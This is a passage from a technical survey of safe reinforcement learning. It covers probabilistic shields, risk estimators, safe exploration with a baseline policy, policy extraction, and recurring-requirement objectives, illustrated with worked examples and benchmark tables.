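The PAC estimator gives an interval that extends by η on either side of a point estimate, where

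η = √( ln(2/δ′) / (2D) ).

D is the number of times the learner has tried the action, and δ′ is the share of the total failure probability that goes to this transition. (The paper prints the formula without the square root, which would make the intervals too narrow. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the shield, includes it.)

The third estimator, linearly updating intervals (LUI), comes from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). It starts from a prior interval and gives it the weight of n imaginary observations. After k slips in D crossings, each end of the interval moves from its old value x to

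(n·x + k) / (n + D).

The experiments use two weights, 5 and 10, and the estimator switches between them depending on whether the new data fit the old interval.

The table applies all three to the chance of a slip. The PAC column assumes a total failure probability of 10%, spread over 1,000 transitions, and uses the observed frequency as its point estimate. The LUI column assumes a prior interval from almost 0 to 1.

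| Data | MAP | PAC | LUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 crossings, no slips | 24% | 0 to 50% | 0 to 33% |
| 2,000 crossings, 20 slips | 1.4% | 0 to 6.0% | 1.0% to 1.5% |

After 2,000 crossings, the upper end of the PAC interval is still above a 5% limit, while the LUI interval is well below it. But only the PAC interval comes with a guarantee. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes that a model learned with LUI need not contain the true one. This is because, under the formula, the width of the LUI interval shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, while random error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. With plenty of data, the LUI interval can therefore easily miss the true probability, though not by much.

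### The shield's horizon and two thresholds

Let σ(s, a) be the highest probability of staying safe for the next h steps if the learner takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows a in s if

σ(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ.

If no action in s passes this test, the shield allows every action that is almost as safe as the best one:

σ(s, a) ≥ max σ(s, a′) − κ, where the maximum runs over all actions a′.

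The default settings are h = 100 steps, θ = 5% and κ = 1%. If three actions keep the learner safe with probabilities of 97%, 96% and 90%, the shield allows the first two. If the probabilities are 90%, 89.5% and 80%, no action passes the first test. The second test then allows the first two, even though the second action carries a risk of 10.5%.

A learner that has obeyed the shield can still end up in a state where no action passes the first test. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state where even the best action has a 40% risk, and otherwise leads to safety. Its overall risk is 4%, so the shield allows it.

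When the risk estimates are intervals, designers also have to decide which end to use. Suppose an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes the worst case of 30% and blocks the action. An optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it, so the learner can find out which figure is closer to the true risk.

However, a robust shield with no data can be loose. Brorholt and colleagues report that before the first update every action typically looks unsafe, so the shield falls back on its second test, which allows any action within κ of the best one. If all actions look equally bad, the shield allows all of them.

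### What the experiments found

The researchers tested 21 configurations in simulation and repeated each run 100 times. The table shows the final policy's average reward and the share of its episodes that were unsafe for three update intervals, all using LUI with a robust shield.

| Environment and its danger | States | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
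| Aircraft: another plane changes altitude at random | 1,665 | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Antlion: an ant may slip towards a predator | 400 | −10.74; 9.7% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes: the learner may slip into a hole | 400 | 78.71; 5.4% | 57.05; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Crossroads: the road with the higher reward is dangerous | 202 | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% |
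| Gravity: a gravity well drags the learner in | 2,000 | −2.32; 0.0% | 8.27; 3.9% | 12.92; 8.2% |

No single update interval is best in every environment. In the gravity environment, longer waits between updates increase reward and usually danger too. In the antlion environment, frequent updates reduce reward and increase danger, possibly because an early update is based on little data and confines the learner to the first route it found.

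Without a shield, the final policy in the gravity environment earned a reward of 30.35 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it crashed in 4.5% of episodes and earned 19.86. The adaptive shield was about as safe but, without those probabilities, earned less than half as much. In most environments, the two shields led to about the same number of violations during training.

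Estimating risk cautiously did not always make the final policy safer. In the aircraft environment, the learner first found a mediocre route and visited it often, which narrowed its interval estimates there. Less familiar routes looked worse because their intervals stayed wide, so the robust shield kept the learner on the mediocre route. An optimistic shield let it explore other routes. In one antlion run of 10,000 episodes, the learners with interval estimates reached the goal along a few narrow paths, while the learner with MAP estimates hardly left the area around the start.

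The horizon h had the largest effect. In the gravity environment, looking 6 steps ahead gave a reward of 24.61 with 47.1% unsafe episodes, while looking 200 steps ahead gave a reward of 1.24 with 1.5%. In the crossroads environment, the learner picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. It chose the dangerous road with horizons of up to 75 steps, which made 40.1% of episodes unsafe, and switched to the safe road with a horizon of 100.

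### Why the 5% threshold doesn't limit the whole period

Several figures in the table are above 5%, although θ was 5% throughout, mainly because the shield ignores past risk, so small risks add up. The shield also checks for a safe continuation that the learner need not follow. The learner can take one small risk on the assumption that it will be careful afterwards, then take another on the same assumption.

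The random actions add to this risk. With a 5% exploration rate, a 100-step episode has a 99.4% chance of including at least one unshielded step.

A risk-budget shield does carry past risk forward, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that no shield can both enforce a probabilistic limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a run enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a harmful action and a harmless one, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50%. A policy that does harm in only one of the rooms is safe, but a policy that does harm in both causes a violation every time. In either room, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other. If it allows the harmful action in both rooms, a policy that does harm in both will break the limit, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy.

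The same paper presents shields that start cautiously and permit more behaviour case by case, either from a log file or while the system runs. The guarantee holds at every stage, but the shields may need many recorded cases before they allow much.

### Exploring with a safe baseline

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) takes the second approach. Its method, SWEET, limits the expected cost of every episode and needs a baseline policy that stays below the limit by a known margin. "Reward-free" means that the learner explores without a reward. In the planning phase that follows, the designers supply a reward and possibly a new safety constraint, and the method computes a policy from the data without further exploration. This suits a learning period that begins before the final task is decided.

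Let τ be the limit on expected cost, on a scale where an episode costs at most 1, and let m be the baseline's margin. For each policy, the method computes an estimated cost and an uncertainty U, which bounds how far the learned model can be wrong about that policy's total cost or reward. U is large for policies that head for rarely tried actions. For a finite MDP, exploration proceeds as follows:

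1. Run the baseline and update the model after each episode.
2. Continue until the baseline's estimated cost plus its U is below τ − m/2.
3. From then on, consider every policy whose estimated cost plus U is at most τ, and run the one with the largest U.
4. Stop when even the largest U is below a set threshold.

Suppose τ is 0.10 and the baseline has a cost of 0.06, so m is 0.04. If the estimate of the baseline's cost is right and U is 0.03, the sum is 0.09, which is above 0.08, so the learner keeps running the baseline. Once U falls to 0.015, the sum is 0.075 and other policies become available. A policy with an estimated cost of 0.05 and a U of 0.04 qualifies, but one with an estimated cost of 0.03 and a U of 0.09 doesn't, even though it may well be safer.

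The learner can still collect data about policies that are too costly to run by themselves, because it can mix them with the baseline. Take a policy with an expected cost of 0.50. If the learner chooses it for one episode in 11, at random, and runs the baseline otherwise, the expected cost is (0.50 + 10 × 0.06)/11 = 0.10, exactly the limit. For every such mixture, there is an ordinary policy that randomises at each step and visits every state and action equally often, so step 3 already covers mixtures. (While U is large, the share has to be smaller.)

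These mixtures are also why data from safe policies can be used to plan under a different constraint. When exploration stops, U is known to be small only for policies within the limit. But if a policy outside the limit had a very large U, mixing it with the baseline would give a policy within the limit that still had a U large enough for exploration to continue. Huang and colleagues use this to show that no policy can have a U above 4/m times the stopping threshold, which is 100 times the threshold when m = 0.04.

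For larger problems, Huang and colleagues describe a second version that also takes random actions at up to two steps per episode, each with probability m/6. This raises the expected cost by at most m/3, and the method reserves that much of the margin in advance.

In the planning phase, the method selects the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost plus U stays within the new limit. With high probability, this policy satisfies the new constraint and its reward is within ε of the best possible.

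### What "nearly no additional" means

Without any safety constraint, the best known methods need on the order of H·S²·A/ε² episodes, where H is the length of an episode and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With safe exploration, the bound becomes

H·S²·A · (1/ζ²) · (1/ε² + 1/m²),

where ζ is the distance between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. The number of episodes grows in the same way with H, S, A and 1/ε as before, and this is what "nearly no additional" refers to. Everything to do with the margins counts as a constant factor.

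That factor can be very large. If planning brings a new constraint, the term 1/ε² also becomes 1/(ε²·ζ′²), where ζ′ is the smallest value of ζ over all the constraints that the designers may impose. For 10 states, two actions, 10-step episodes and ε = 0.1, the bounds are:

| Setting | Episodes |
|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 200,000 |
| Wide margins: ζ = 0.5, m = 0.4 | 850,000 |
| Narrow margins: ζ = 0.1, m = 0.04 | 145 million |
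| Narrow margins and a new constraint with ζ′ = 0.1 | 2.1 billion |

The title is therefore fair for a system that operates far from its limits, and misleading for one that operates close to them.

Huang and colleagues promise zero violations during exploration, where a violation means running a policy whose expected cost exceeds τ. With τ = 0.10 and a cost of 1 per fall, the robot could fall about 1,000 times in 10,000 episodes without a violation. The mixture above can even run a policy that makes the robot fall half the time, as long as it runs that policy rarely enough. If τ is zero, the baseline's expected cost can't be below it, so the method doesn't apply. SWEET therefore reconciles strict limits with data collection only for designers who can tolerate occasional harm and who know the cost of each action in each state beforehand.

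*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* removes the last requirement. Its learner measures costs and several kinds of reward, such as speed and energy use, while it explores. The designers can then choose any trade-off between these objectives. Every policy the learner runs satisfies the constraint with high probability, provided the designers know a strictly safe policy. If they don't know that policy's costs, the learner estimates them cautiously and the guarantee still holds. The loss in performance shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the loss takes four times as many episodes.

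Other work uses similar terms for weaker guarantees. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) points out that one published claim of zero violation holds only on average over the policies the learner runs. With a limit of 0.10, a learner could run one policy at 0.15 and another at 0.05 and still satisfy the claim, because the average is 0.10. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) also explores without a reward, but it allows small violations and aims to keep both their total and the number of episodes low.

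*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) goes furthest in this direction and recommends exploring aggressively at the start so that most later episodes are safer. Its bound on total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so 100 times as many episodes raise the bound about tenfold. Aggressive early exploration is reasonable for a system that will run for a long time, but in a bounded learning period the dangerous start may take up most of the time.

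### When the designers don't know the transition graph

The methods described so far use a known graph or a known baseline. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) starts with neither, so its learner has to discover danger by encountering it. The method learns a small model containing only what matters for safety.

On a grid with pits and slippery tiles, for example, the designers describe each position only by its terrain type and the directions of any adjacent pits. An episode is then a sequence of these observations and actions. The IOALERGIA algorithm arranges the sequences in a tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a branch. It merges points in the tree if what follows them is statistically similar, then converts the transition counts into probabilities. The result is an MDP, from which the researchers compute a shield that allows an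 action if its probability of staying safe for two steps is at least 95% of the safest action's.

The model has gaps wherever the learner has not yet tried an action, and the researchers fill them differently during and after training. During training, they assume that an unknown action does not affect safety, so the shield allows it. For the final shield, they assume that an unknown action leads directly to a violation, so the shield blocks it. Blocking unknown actions during training would prevent exploration, but afterward it restricts the system to actions the data support. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that future work try a similar schedule, starting with an optimistic shield and raising the safety threshold later.

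Tappler and colleagues tested the method on 24 grids of three types, with 30,000 training episodes per run and 30 repetitions. The shield made little difference in small grids. In the fourth-smallest "zigzag" grid, where the direct route passes close to pits, shielded learners first reached the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded learners took about twice as long. In the largest grid with walls, shielded learners reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded learners still did not after 30,000. In the third type of grid, which has slippery shortcuts, learners found safe paths just as quickly without a shield.

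The shield helped most where the learned model was much smaller than the grid. In the smallest grids with walls, the model was slightly larger than the grid, because positions that look alike can have different futures and the algorithm has to add states to distinguish them.

The method reduces violations but does not guarantee a limit on them. In the zigzag grids, average reward began near −100, the penalty for falling into a pit, because almost every early episode ended that way. In the largest zigzag grid, some shielded runs still had many violations at the end of training. This rules out the method for a first learning period on a physical robot, though it could work in a simulator beforehand.

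### Signs of trouble

**Unvisited pairs of states and actions.** Exploration carries risk, so a good learner doesn't try pairs that its policy will never need. A gap in the data matters if it might hide a better or safer route. The shield's list doesn't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions with too little data, but designers can tell them apart by logging both ends of the risk interval for every blocked action. With a limit of 20%, an interval from 25% to 30% means the action is dangerous, while an interval from 10% to 30% means data is missing. If most blocked actions near the learner's usual route are missing data, the learning period has stalled. For pairs that remain rare, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* keeps the baseline's choices instead of trusting the estimate.

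A shield normally intervenes often at first. In four of the five environments that Brorholt and colleagues tested, most estimators needed only one or two updates before the shield could mostly apply its main threshold. In the aircraft environment, the estimates improved much more slowly because the other plane moves at random, and a shield based on PAC intervals sometimes never became precise enough. If the rate of intervention stops falling from one update to the next, more time under the same rules probably won't help, and the designers need better prior knowledge, a tighter estimator or a different limit. A drop in reward just after an update is a weaker sign of trouble, since this happened in three environments and reward recovered as the learner adapted to the new shield.

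**No safe action left.** In SWEET, the baseline is always available at the start of an episode, and a strict shield never leaves the safe region if its model is right. With the other shields, the learner can reach a state where no action is safe enough. Both fallback rules then compare the actions only with one another, so they can allow every action. In the final shield of Tappler and colleagues, this happens when every action in a state is unknown, because each then has a safety probability of zero and so reaches 95% of the best. Under the κ rule of Brorholt and colleagues, it happens when all actions look equally bad. The list of allowed actions can therefore be longest where the learner is in the most danger or has the least data, so the program should report every use of a fallback rule separately. On a physical system, the first such report is a reason to stop exploring and take the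 safest known action.

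## Extracting a safe and near-optimal policy

When the learning period ends, the designers have a list of allowed actions, the learner's estimates of how good each action is and, in many methods, a learned model. Extraction turns these into a fixed policy. The result depends on whether the designers search the policies the learner has already run, the policies that use only allowed actions, or all safe policies.

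The small MDP from Junges and colleagues shows the difference. The learner chooses a or b in s₀, then c or d if it reaches s₁. The probability of reaching the bad state must not exceed 0.3. Suppose that a costs 1, b costs 3, c costs 5 and d costs 20.

| Policy | Probability of reaching the bad state | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| a, then c | 0.36 (unsafe) | 4 |
| b, then c | 0.24 | 5 |
| b, then d | 0.16 | 11 |
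| a, then d | 0.24 | 13 |

Suppose the learning period allowed a, b and d but not c, and every run that reached s₁ started with a. The best policy seen is then "a, then d", at a cost of 13. The best policy within the allowed actions is "b, then d", at a cost of 11, which the learner can work out from the costs of b and d even though it never ran them together. The safe-optimal policy is "b, then c", at a cost of 5. The learner can't find it because it was never allowed to try c, and a longer learning period under the same rules wouldn't help.

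The best policy seen has measured performance, but choosing the best of many noisy measurements makes the chosen policy look better than it is. Among 100 equally good policies, the highest measured average will typically be about 2.5 standard errors above their true value.

If the permitted risk is zero, the largest permissive policy includes every safe policy, so the best policy within the actions it allows is also the safe-optimal one.

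### Taking the best allowed action

The simplest extraction uses the table that Q-learning produces. For each state and action, the table holds an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each state, the designers store the allowed action with the highest value. Brorholt and colleagues use the same rule during training when the shield blocks the learner's first choice. Their algorithm returns the policy, the shield and the estimated model, which are all the designers need.

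Suppose a strict shield kept the delivery robot off the ledge throughout the learning period. With a reward of 1 on every trip and a discount factor of 0.9, "road" has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of "ledge" was never updated, so it may still be at an optimistic starting value of 30, but extraction compares only allowed actions and therefore stores "road".

In a finite MDP with a memoryless shield, whose list of allowed actions depends only on the current state, the extracted policy behaves exactly as if the shield had stayed on forever. Once learning stops, the values and the lists no longer change, so the shielded learner always takes the same action in the same state. Storing that action for every state therefore gives the same rewards and the same probability of a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after learning, which is consistent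 with this result because they consider the learner's own policy, without this filter.

The extracted policy also inherits the shield's mistakes. If the shield allows a 5% risk on every trip because it doesn't account for past risk, the extracted policy takes that risk on every trip too.

Even this simple procedure can go wrong if the values in the table are based on actions that the final policy can't take. Suppose a corridor forks. On the left, a blocked action gives a reward of 10 and an allowed one gives 1, while on the right an allowed action gives 5. If the learner tried the blocked action during unshielded exploration and its updates consider all actions, it will value the left branch at 10. The extracted policy will then turn left and get 1 instead of 5. To prevent this, the updates must consider only allowed actions.

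The same problem arises if the list changes at the end of the period. Tappler and colleagues switch after training to a more cautious shield that blocks untried actions. The algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues returns a shield that doesn't use the data from the last batch of episodes, so designers may want to compute a new one. In both cases the values come from training under a different list. Designers who have a learned model can avoid the mismatch by using it to compute a new policy under the final list.

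### When extraction and a permanent shield differ

A neural network computes its output for each state as it arises, and large problems have too many states to go through beforehand. The designers therefore have to keep running the shield alongside the network to filter its choices. They could instead train a second network to imitate the filtered choices, but it might make mistakes in states that the training data didn't cover.

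Removing the shield and hoping that the network has learned to be safe is riskier still. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, learners trained with a shield did worse without it than a learner that never had one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also warns against switching the shield off suddenly, because the learner relies on it too heavily. The paper suggests applying the shield with a gradually decreasing probability, so that the learner experiences the consequences of bad actions. This makes sense when the shield is too cautious and a violation is unfortunate but not critical, but it would mean letting the robot fall off the ledge.

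Sometimes the network isn't a complete policy. In the experiments of *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a separate program turns the network's output into a mixture of actions that the risk budget permits. Roughly, the network outputs a first-choice action and a backup, and the program uses the first choice as often as the budget allows. Without the program, the agent would always take the first choice.

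**Risk budgets.** A policy with a risk budget has to remember how much is left. Suppose the robot slips on 5% of ledge trips, has a total risk budget of 10%, and earns nothing after a slip. It can take the ledge twice and the road from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth

2.85 + 0.9 × 0.95 × (2.85 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 10) ≈ 12.6,

where 2.85 is the average reward of a ledge trip. A policy without memory must treat every visit to the depot alike. If it takes the ledge with any fixed probability above zero, the robot will eventually fall. The best safe policy without memory is therefore to stay on the road, which is worth 10.

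In the 2025 paper, the final policy updates its risk budget after every step, as the learner does during training. The policy works without the original shield, but the designers have to deploy the update rule as part of it. If they also give the final policy a new budget of 10%, they accept that risk on top of any risk the learner took during the learning period.

Memory alone doesn't invalidate the equivalence with a permanent shield. If the memory has finitely many values, such as a count of ledge trips from zero to two, the designers can store one action for each combination of state and memory value.

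An extracted policy can't adapt when the environment changes, for example when a wheel wears out or a new obstacle appears, whereas designers can update a permanent shield. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Follow the STARs* that a shield built into training requires a new policy after every change, while a shield applied at deployment often requires only a new shield. Their shield handles a permanently failed actuator by marking the affected actions as unsafe. An extracted policy could rank all the allowed actions and use the next one if the first is unavailable, but the ranking would still reflect the old environment.

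### Searching one safe set after another

When the permitted risk is above zero, any single permissive policy may leave out the safe-optimal one, so Junges and colleagues search several in turn. The designers need the transition probabilities and lower and upper bounds on the cost of each action.

The obvious method is to run every safe policy and keep the cheapest. But with two actions in each of 20 states, there are over a million deterministic policies. The iterative procedure tests whole sets of them at once. It begins by setting every cost to its lower bound, then repeats these steps:

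1. A solver computes a safe permissive policy that leaves out the policies already tried. It does this with one extra constraint for each tried policy, which forbids at least one of that policy's actions.
2. The learner explores within the permissive policy, replaces the assumed costs with the real ones and finds the cheapest policy in the set.
3. The program computes the cheapest policy in the whole MDP, ignoring safety. Its cost is a lower bound, because removing the safety requirement can only make the best policy cheaper and untried actions still have their lowest possible cost.
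4. The search ends if the best safe policy so far meets the designers' cost target, if its cost equals the lower bound, or if the solver finds no more safe policies. Otherwise, the next round begins.

In the small MDP, suppose the designers know only that c costs at least 0. The first permissive policy allows a, b and d, and the learner finds "b, then d" at a cost of 11. The lower bound is 1, which is the cost of "a, then c" if c costs 0. After the program excludes both tried policies, the only safe one left is "b, then c". In the second round, the learner tries it and finds that c costs 5, for a total of 5. The lower bound rises to 4. In the third round, the solver finds nothing more, which proves that 5 is optimal.

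The solver could, by luck, have allowed b, c and d in the first round. The learner would then have found the optimal policy immediately, but it would still have had to try "a, then d" to prove that no safe policy had a lower cost. The lower bound can't prove this, because "a, then c" has a cost of 4 no matter how much the learner learns about costs.

This is why the procedure may find an optimal policy long before it can prove that the policy is optimal. It needs only one permissive policy that includes the optimal policy to find it, but the proof requires either a lower bound that matches the policy's cost or an exhaustive search of the other safe policies. Junges and colleagues prove that the procedure always finds the optimum eventually, but in the worst case it goes through every safe policy.

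### What the benchmarks found

Junges and colleagues tested the procedure on three kinds of simulated task. In Janitor, a robot crosses a grid using as little fuel as possible while avoiding a janitor who moves at random. In the second task, a machine such as a sawmill follows a line, and higher speeds make it more likely to stray. In the third, an explorer crosses a grid and must not travel too far without getting a message through to its controller. The table gives selected rounds. The procedure doesn't know the true optimum, which the researchers also report for comparison.

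| Task | States | True optimum | Round | Lower bound | Cost of best policy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 88.6 | 1 | 84 | 88.6 |
| Following a line | 455 | 716.0 | 1 | 715.4 | 717.1 |
| | | | 13 | 715.9 | 716.5 |
| Communicating explorer, small | 823 | 54.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 113.3 |
| | | | 2 | 0.3 | 74.9 |
| | | | 3 | 0.3 | 57.3 |
| Communicating explorer, large | 1,495 | 72.9 | 1 | 0.42 | 163.1 |
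| | | | 7 | 0.42 | 78.2 |

In Janitor, the first round found an optimal policy, but the lower bound of 84 proved only that the policy's cost was within 4.6 of the optimum. Computing the permissive policy took more than twice as long in the second round as in the first, and the second round changed neither the bound nor the gap. Most designers would stop after one round, since further rounds could reduce the cost by at most about 5%.

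For the small communicating explorer, the policy from the third round costs only 5% more than the optimum. But the lower bound stays at 0.3, so the procedure can't rule out a safe policy with almost 200 times lower cost. The bound is so low because sending messages costs far more than moving, so an explorer that never communicates has a very low cost, even though it breaks the safety requirement. More rounds of learning can't raise the bound, since the cost of moving really is that low.

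Junges and colleagues suggest using multi-objective model checking to get a better bound, since it accounts for the safety limit when computing the lowest possible cost. In the small MDP, this raises the lower bound from 4 to 4.5. A policy that chooses a or b with equal probability and then takes c achieves that cost, and it reaches the bad state with probability exactly 0.3. The "optimum" of 5 is therefore optimal only among deterministic policies, the only ones the experiments considered.

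The procedure fits a bounded learning period because the designers can stop after any round and use the best policy so far, which is safe even if nobody has proved it optimal. Learning can also be short. Each action's cost is a fixed number, so the learner needs to try each allowed action only once in each state, and the designers can then calculate the lowest-cost policy from the known probabilities. But every round adds runs that use up some of the total permitted risk, and in Janitor a single run may carry a 10% chance of a collision.

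### Requirements that something must keep happening

Some requirements demand that an agent do something again and again, rather than avoid certain states. For example, a patrol robot may have to keep returning to a checkpoint. Křetínský and colleagues study these requirements in a general form called a parity objective. Each state has a number, and the smallest number that appears infinitely often in a run must be even. If the checkpoint has the number 0 and every other state has 1, the robot meets the objective exactly when it visits the checkpoint infinitely often.

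When the requirement is only to avoid something, the designers can first compute the allowed actions, and the learner can then combine them in any way without breaking the requirement. This method fails for a recurring requirement, because no single action breaks it. The robot may skip the checkpoint for a thousand days, as long as it always returns eventually. If skipping is always allowed, the robot may never visit the checkpoint, but forbidding it can greatly reduce the reward. Křetínský and colleagues note that turning a parity objective into an avoidance requirement can lead to policies whose reward is arbitrarily far from the best possible. The final policy therefore has to interleave visits to the checkpoint with more rewarding actions.

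In one of their examples, a learner repeatedly chooses between actions a and b. Only a can lead to the required state, and taking a forever reaches it infinitely often with probability one. The learner doesn't know which action earns more, so it tries each n times and compares the results. If a looks better, it takes a forever. If b looks better, it takes b for K steps, then a once, and repeats this pattern forever.

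Suppose b pays 0.8 on average, a pays 0.5, and each counts as one step. The long-run average is then

(0.8K + 0.5) / (K + 1) = 0.8 − 0.3 / (K + 1).

To lose at most 0.01 compared with always taking b, the learner needs K + 1 ≥ 30, so the smallest K is 29, which gives an average of 0.79. The initial trials don't affect this figure because a finite number of steps can't change an average over infinitely many.

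The number of trials of each action, n, depends on how much average reward the learner may lose by choosing the wrong action. If each action gives a reward of either 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 98 trials of each are enough to estimate both averages to within 0.15 with 95% confidence, which identifies the better action when the true gap is 0.3. But the learner doesn't know the gap in advance, so to ensure with the same confidence that it loses at most 0.01, it has to estimate both averages to within 0.005, which takes about 88,000 trials of each action.

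Using K = 29 also requires that there be no limit on how long the robot can stay away from the checkpoint. If it must visit at least once in every 20 steps, a violation occurs at a definite moment, so the requirement becomes a simple avoidance requirement. A strict shield can enforce it by counting the steps since the last visit, provided the robot has an action that is certain to reach the checkpoint in time. If action a is certain to do so, the robot can take action b for at most 19 steps in a row, and the loss rises to 0.015.

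### What finite and infinite memory can guarantee

The policy in this example needs only finite memory, to record the result of the trials and its position in the pattern. A policy with infinite memory can keep learning forever. Křetínský and colleagues alternate between exploring and following the best policy so far, with both phases growing longer. The estimates keep improving, and exploration takes up a shrinking share of the time.

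They ask what the learner can guarantee with each kind of memory when the requirement must hold either with probability one or on every possible run. The learner knows the transition graph and a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves or the rewards. The table covers a region in which the robot can get from any state to any other. "Free roaming" means the robot still meets the requirement if it visits every state in the region infinitely often.

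| Requirement | Memory | Guaranteed long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| None | Infinite | The best, with probability one |
| Must hold with probability one | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Must hold with probability one, free roaming | Infinite | The best, with probability one |
| Must hold on every run, free roaming | Infinite | The best, with probability at least 1 − δ |
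| Must hold on every run, no free roaming | Infinite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ |

To meet the requirement on every run, the learner needs a fallback. Suppose a is now certain to reach the checkpoint, while b gives more reward but reaches it only 10% of the time. The learner takes b for long stretches, and if a whole stretch passes without a visit to the checkpoint, it switches to a forever. If every stretch lasts 50 steps, each has about a 0.5% chance of triggering the switch, so the learner would eventually switch with probability one. If the stretches instead grow from 50 steps to 100, then 150 and so on, the total chance of ever switching stays near 0.5%. The learner needs infinite memory here because it has to count to ever larger numbers.

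Křetínský and colleagues also prove that several stronger guarantees are impossible:

- With finite memory, no learner can guarantee a near-optimal reward with probability one, or exactly the best reward with high probability, even without a recurring requirement. It can store only a limited amount of evidence, and there is always some chance that this evidence is misleading.
- If the requirement must hold on every run, the learner can't always guarantee the best reward with probability one, even with free roaming and infinite memory. After a long enough run of bad luck it has to switch to the fallback, and such a run always has some chance of occurring.
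- Without free roaming, even infinite memory may not help. Suppose two rooms each allow the robot to meet the requirement, but it may pass through the hallway between them only finitely often. It has to choose a room after a finite amount of learning, and it may choose the worse one.

A final policy that no longer learns has only finite evidence about its environment, so a bounded learning period can realistically guarantee only a near-optimal reward with high probability. Even this can take a long time, because the number of exploration steps in the proof grows exponentially with the number of states.

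### Adding the requirement after learning

Anand and colleagues take a policy already trained for reward and use a shield to add a recurring requirement while it runs. The shield needs the transition graph but not the transition probabilities. It counts how many chances the policy has had to take a required action since last taking it, and raises that action's probability in proportion to the count.

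Suppose the policy takes the required action 2% of the time. Without the shield, it has a 33% chance of taking that action at least once in 20 opportunities. If the shield adds 0.01 to the action's weight after each missed opportunity and rescales the weights to sum to one, the chance rises to 89%. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls below a small threshold. After enough missed opportunities, only the required action is left, so the policy must eventually take it.

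Designers can change the size of the increase while the system runs, for example to send a robot to its charger more urgently when the battery is low. Anand and colleagues prove that, if the requirement can be met from every state, a small enough increase and threshold keep the discounted reward within any chosen distance of the original policy's. This guarantee is limited because discounting gives late rewards almost no weight, so the shield can preserve the reward by enforcing the requirement very late. They report a similar result for the long-run average reward that avoids this weakness, but it requires that the robot can get from any state to any other in the region where it can meet the requirement.

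Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, build the requirement into the learning instead. Křetínský and colleagues had left open whether a learner could obtain their guarantees without estimating a model. Kazemi and colleagues develop such a model-free method for absolute liveness requirements, which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. The method puts the requirement first, then maximises average reward among the policies that meet it. It learns in a single run, without restarts.

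The method combines the MDP with an automaton that tracks progress on the requirement. The combination can create dead ends, even if the robot can reach every state of the original MDP from every other, because the automaton may enter a state that it can't leave. Kazemi and colleagues redesign the automaton and its rewards so that the learner can always recover, and prove that learning then converges to an optimal policy. But designers can't determine from convergence alone how many steps a learning period needs, and the method doesn't protect against a fall. Absolute liveness excludes rules such as "never reach the bottom of the slope". The delivery robot's environment also doesn't satisfy the method's assumptions, because a robot at the bottom can never return to the depot.

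## Checking the final policy and deciding whether to remove the shield

So far, the final policy has either run only with the shield or not run at all. Before the designers remove the shield, they need to know whether the system is in a state the policy can handle, how likely a violation is in the worst case, and how the policy behaves in a simulator without the shield. They also have to decide in advance what would make them restore it.

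### The state at handover

If the learning period ends with the system in the safe region, some policy can prevent violations forever from there, but the final policy may not. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a wall at step N. Full braking would stop it within 15 metres, so the car is in the safe region, but the final policy brakes gently and needs 25 metres to stop.

The designers therefore have to compute the final policy's own safe region, the states from which the policy never causes a violation. They can find these states by running the elimination loop for allowed actions with only the policy's action allowed in each state. The shield stays on until the system is in one of these states, and then the policy can take over. The car would brake hard under the shield and switch to the final policy once it has stopped, if the policy is safe from there.

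If there are too many states to list, the designers can start from the current state and work forwards. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses a routine that collects every state the policy could reach after one step, two steps and so on, up to a chosen number. The policy fails the check if any of these states lies outside the shield's safe set. If the designers keep a list of all the states collected and it stops growing, the result also holds for all later steps.

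A system that can't observe its state directly needs a stricter check. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* keeps a list of every state the system could be in, given its observations and actions so far. Keeping this list requires only the transition graph. When the final policy takes over, it must be safe from every state on the list.

Like a strict shield, this check does not cover transitions absent from the graph, and it is too strict for designers who accept some risk.

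### The worst-case probability of a violation

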